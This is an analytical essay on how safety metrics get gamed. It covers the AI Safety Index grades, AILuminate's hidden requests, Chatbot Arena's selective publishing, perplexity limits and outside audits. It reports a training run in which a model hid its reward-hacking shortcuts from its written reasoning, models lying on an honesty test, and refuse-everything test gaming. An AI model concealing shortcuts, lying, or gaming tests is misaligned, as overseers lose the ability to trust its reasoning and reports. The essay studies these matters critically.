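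The company shouldn't close every loophole by dictating how people work. Manheim gives the example of a school that measures teachers' classroom hours and then finds they are neglecting preparation. If the school also requires fixed preparation hours, teachers can no longer decide what would help their pupils most.

The company could introduce the scheme at five plants chosen at random and compare them with the other five. This would reveal only large effects, because if each group has about 100 injuries a year, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 25. The comparison would also need an independent survey of injuries, because the scheme might change how many injuries are logged.

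### When to stop measuring

Manheim would abandon a metric when the harm from its perverse incentives outweighs the benefit of better motivation, or when good measurement would cost more than it could achieve. The case is stronger where people already care about the work. Manheim cites research on civil servants in which autonomy was more effective than close monitoring. The LSE summary gives policing as an example of work where the available targets are only proxies and the pressure to meet them can make performance worse. (It also lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, which is odd given what Bevan and Hamblin found.)

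Stopping can do harm too. Wales stopped publishing school league tables after gaining control of its schools, while England kept them. The LSE summary cites research by a Bristol team that concluded this lowered Welsh pupils' grades at 16. League tables rank schools by exam results, so some of England's advantage may have come from teaching to the test. When England dropped its target for less urgent ambulance calls in 2004, the number of trusts meeting the old standard fell from 11 to 7. But it had already fallen from 18 to 11 in the previous two years, so dropping the target can't fully explain the decline.

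An organisation can stop rewarding a figure and still collect it. Hamblin and Shuker point out that a hospital needs to know how long patients spend in its emergency department to run it safely, whether or not there is a target. New Zealand stopped publicly reporting its hospitals' performance against national targets in 2018, but the hospitals still needed to know those times. Refusing to collect a figure at all, as Hong Kong did with national income, also removes the chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

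Dropping a measure is therefore easiest to defend when nobody would act on it, or when people can notice trouble in some other way. The chemical company could stop counting how many staff finish its ethics course if the count has never led to a decision and staff have a confidential way to report misconduct. It should keep measuring corrosion in its pressure vessels even if no bonuses depend on the results, because otherwise the first sign of a badly corroded vessel may be an explosion.

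## What happens when AI companies are scored for safety?

AI companies, like chemical plants, are hard to score for safety because the accidents people worry about most are rare or have never happened. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect measures. Some scores cover a company's conduct, such as the policies it publishes, the staff it assigns to safety and the incidents it reports. Others cover how its models behave, usually as the share of dangerous requests that a model handles safely in a test. A company could do well on one kind of score and badly on the other, for example by publishing excellent policies and then releasing a model that tells people how to make explosives.

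### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, mainly on their conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. These are the overall results, with the grades for three of the domains:

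| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
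| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

All nine companies scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Information sharing is also the domain where a company can most easily raise its score without improving safety, because at least six of its ten indicators depend on the company publishing, signing or answering something. For example, a company gets credit for signing the European Union's code of practice, for endorsing a statement that superintelligence should not be built until scientists agree it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey.

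This domain measures openness, so a company can legitimately raise its score by publishing more. But the overall grade combines openness with everything else. xAI finished 0.05 below the lowest passing grade, and moving from D to D+ in one domain adds 0.05 to the overall score. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, so it could conceivably have passed just by answering again.

Companies can also earn credit on other indicators by publishing documents, such as a whistleblowing policy that nobody dares to use or a safety framework that they later rewrite. Four of the nine companies had no safety framework but got some credit for signing general commitments that one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". The indicator for human uplift trials is much harder to satisfy with documents alone. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps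 people to cause harm, and none of the companies had run one on the flagship model under review.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' individual claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but says little about it. As with Volkswagen's perfect mark for compliance, a good grade may partly reflect how well the company writes about itself.

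### The case for the index

The experts' discretion protects the index from some gaming. A company can't work out the easiest way to raise its grade when it doesn't know how seven people will weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The experts also compared policies with what companies had done. They thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides, although both companies had done fairly well on safety tests.

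The institute also kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it harder for companies to drop a promise quietly. The experts noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

The index may also influence companies directly. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That is plausible, given how hospitals in Wisconsin responded to a public ranking, but Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so.

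Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. If all the experts grade harshly, every company's grade will be too low, but the ranking may still be right. Mistral's objection casts more doubt on the ranking. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can add the safety controls they need. It says the index penalises this approach. The experts might reply that customers can also remove controls, but better data won't settle a disagreement about what a safe company should do.

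The index is better at prompting questions than at measuring performance precisely, which in Bevan and Hood's terms makes it more of a "tin opener" than a "dial". An F for risk assessment is a good reason to ask a company what testing it does, but the difference between 0.88 and 0.87 is meaningless. If a company paid its executives for a higher grade, they would probably produce more documents without necessarily making its systems safer.

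### Hidden questions

Tests of model behaviour avoid some of these problems because the tester can see what the model does. Their main weakness is that a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them. The industry nonprofit MLCommons protects the questions in its safety test, AILuminate, in several ways. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the test, which measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons.

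MLCommons commissioned 24,000 requests and divided them at random into two halves, so neither half should be harder than the other. Developers can practise on one half, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential for official grading. With 12,000 requests in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points between a model's rates of unacceptable answers. If a model gave unacceptable answers to 1% of the practice requests and 2% of the official ones, its developer would almost certainly have tuned it to the practice set, deliberately or not.

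MLCommons also hides the models it uses to mark the answers. A developer with copies of these models could use them to filter out every chatbot answer that would lose marks. The chatbot would then get a perfect score but still give any dangerous answers that the models fail to detect.

Hiding the official requests doesn't protect them forever. Testing a model usually means sending the requests to its developer's computers, and Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways a test can fail. Models also improve until nearly all of them pass, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. MLCommons (2026) therefore keeps requests in reserve and plans to replace old ones when statistics show that they have stopped separating models, rather than on a fixed date. It cites a separate project, BenchRisk, which scored 26 AI benchmarks out of 100 for how well they would last. The median was 5, and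 AILuminate scored 75.

Developers can still game a test even when its requests are new and secret. A chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade because it would never give an unacceptable answer, but it would be useless. MLCommons discourages developers from training a model to refuse whole topics because the test covers them, and may exclude developers who do. Also measuring how often the chatbot answers harmless questions would help detect this. Models can also pass by accident. In a pilot that combined pictures with text, some systems seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

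The test also leaves out the most determined users. It consists of single requests, some of which use simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who kept adapting to a model's replies would get many more unacceptable answers. MLCommons also isn't fully independent of the companies it grades, because employees of Google and Meta helped to develop the test.

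### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also improve a score by choosing which results people see. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site measures popularity, not safety, but the same tactic would work on a safety test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between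 them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can keep the best of many scores benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena's better answer was that the advantage, which it estimated at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falls towards zero as people cast new votes on the published model. It also said that any developer could test several versions, and that finding the best one is a legitimate use of the site. This is fair if voters prefer the better model, but a developer might equally select the version that flatters them most.

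The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's response on social media did not address the scores that developers leave unpublished. Arena later promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many private versions each developer could test at once, for example to three. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclosed this interest in the outcome.

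Luck affects scores less on larger safety tests. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and each gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests. On a test with 1,000 requests, the luckiest version will typically give about five dangerous answers instead of ten, so it will look twice as safe as it is. On a test with 12,000 requests, the luckiest version will typically give about 100 instead of 120. AILuminate's length is therefore a partial defence. This matters because its first version did not strictly limit how often a developer could have models tested.

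### A penalty on what a model writes

Developers also use measures of behaviour when training a model, and training can corrupt a measure much faster than a bonus can. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see when a model takes a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

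Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would therefore overstate any improvement from the penalty.

The plant manager's injury log had the same problem, because the count fell partly when more injuries went unrecorded. The model need not have meant to deceive anyone. Training makes whatever earns a better score more common, and a model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In effect, it uses the written reasoning only for diagnosis, as a company might do with near-miss reports.

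### A limit that each company measures for itself

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies disagreed in public about how to measure a model's abilities. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models can become, and not pass a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's case for using perplexity as a shared measure.

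Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. OpenAI measures its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

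Loss is an attractive measure of capability because it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, while a limit on computing power alone would not account for better methods. But companies usually want their models to look capable, and a limit on capability would give a company that wants to keep building a reason to make its model look less capable than it is.

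Anthropic's original safety policy would have required it to slow down if its models became capable enough to be dangerous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

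Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for several of OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

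| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI might dispute another company's exact scores, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4.5 to be the more capable model.

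Another drawback is that companies can shift the number through how they set up the training or format the test. For example, they could change the size of the fragments into which a model splits text. Suppose the values of −ln(p) for a passage add up to 1,000. If a model splits the passage into 1,000 fragments, its loss per fragment is 1.0. If another model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 800 longer fragments, its loss is 1.25, and it looks much weaker. Companies could close this loophole by reporting the loss per character, but there would be others.

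Kaplan also worries that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more work into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They would be like the plant manager who neglects pressure vessels to prevent slips, except that the work left out of the limit might itself cause harm.

Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning is the best supported of the three. Nobody has shown that a company manipulated its loss, and no company had a reason to while there was no limit. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies' positions are closer than the dispute suggests. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

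Adding more measures still leaves the question of who takes them. Each company currently calculates its models' loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures are falling but not the figures themselves. It is sensible to keep the code secret, because this stops it from leaking into the training data. But the company subject to the limit would then hold the test material and score itself, whereas MLCommons keeps its questions secret from the developers it grades. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals name no outside checker, while Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

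### Outside reviews and audits

An outside reviewer with access can learn things that a public score leaves out. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that judgement in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

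METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This doubt matters more than the agreement about the level of risk. A reassuring result from a method that might miss the danger is like a low injury rate at a refinery with neglected equipment, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

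METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index could not have considered evidence like this, because they worked from public documents and whatever companies chose to put in the survey.

Companies can still choose how much of this scrutiny to accept. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. If the plan works, it will be a much stronger check than a survey, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become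 awkward.

Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced AI models will need an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The AI Safety Index's experts welcomed the requirement but warned that it would matter only if the authorities enforced it rigorously. Gujarat's experience suggests that the results will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

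Gallagher, writing about the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that an audit proves little if the company wrote the rules. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model lied 49% of the time. That model would have passed even an honest audit against xAI's standard, though one result just under the limit isn't evidence of manipulation.

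Gallagher also says that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's AI safety law and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. An auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed the thinner one.

Some people defend leaving the details to companies. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Financial auditing offers an alternative. In the United States, a specialist nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies being audited, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. It would also have to stop those bodies from competing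 by being lenient.
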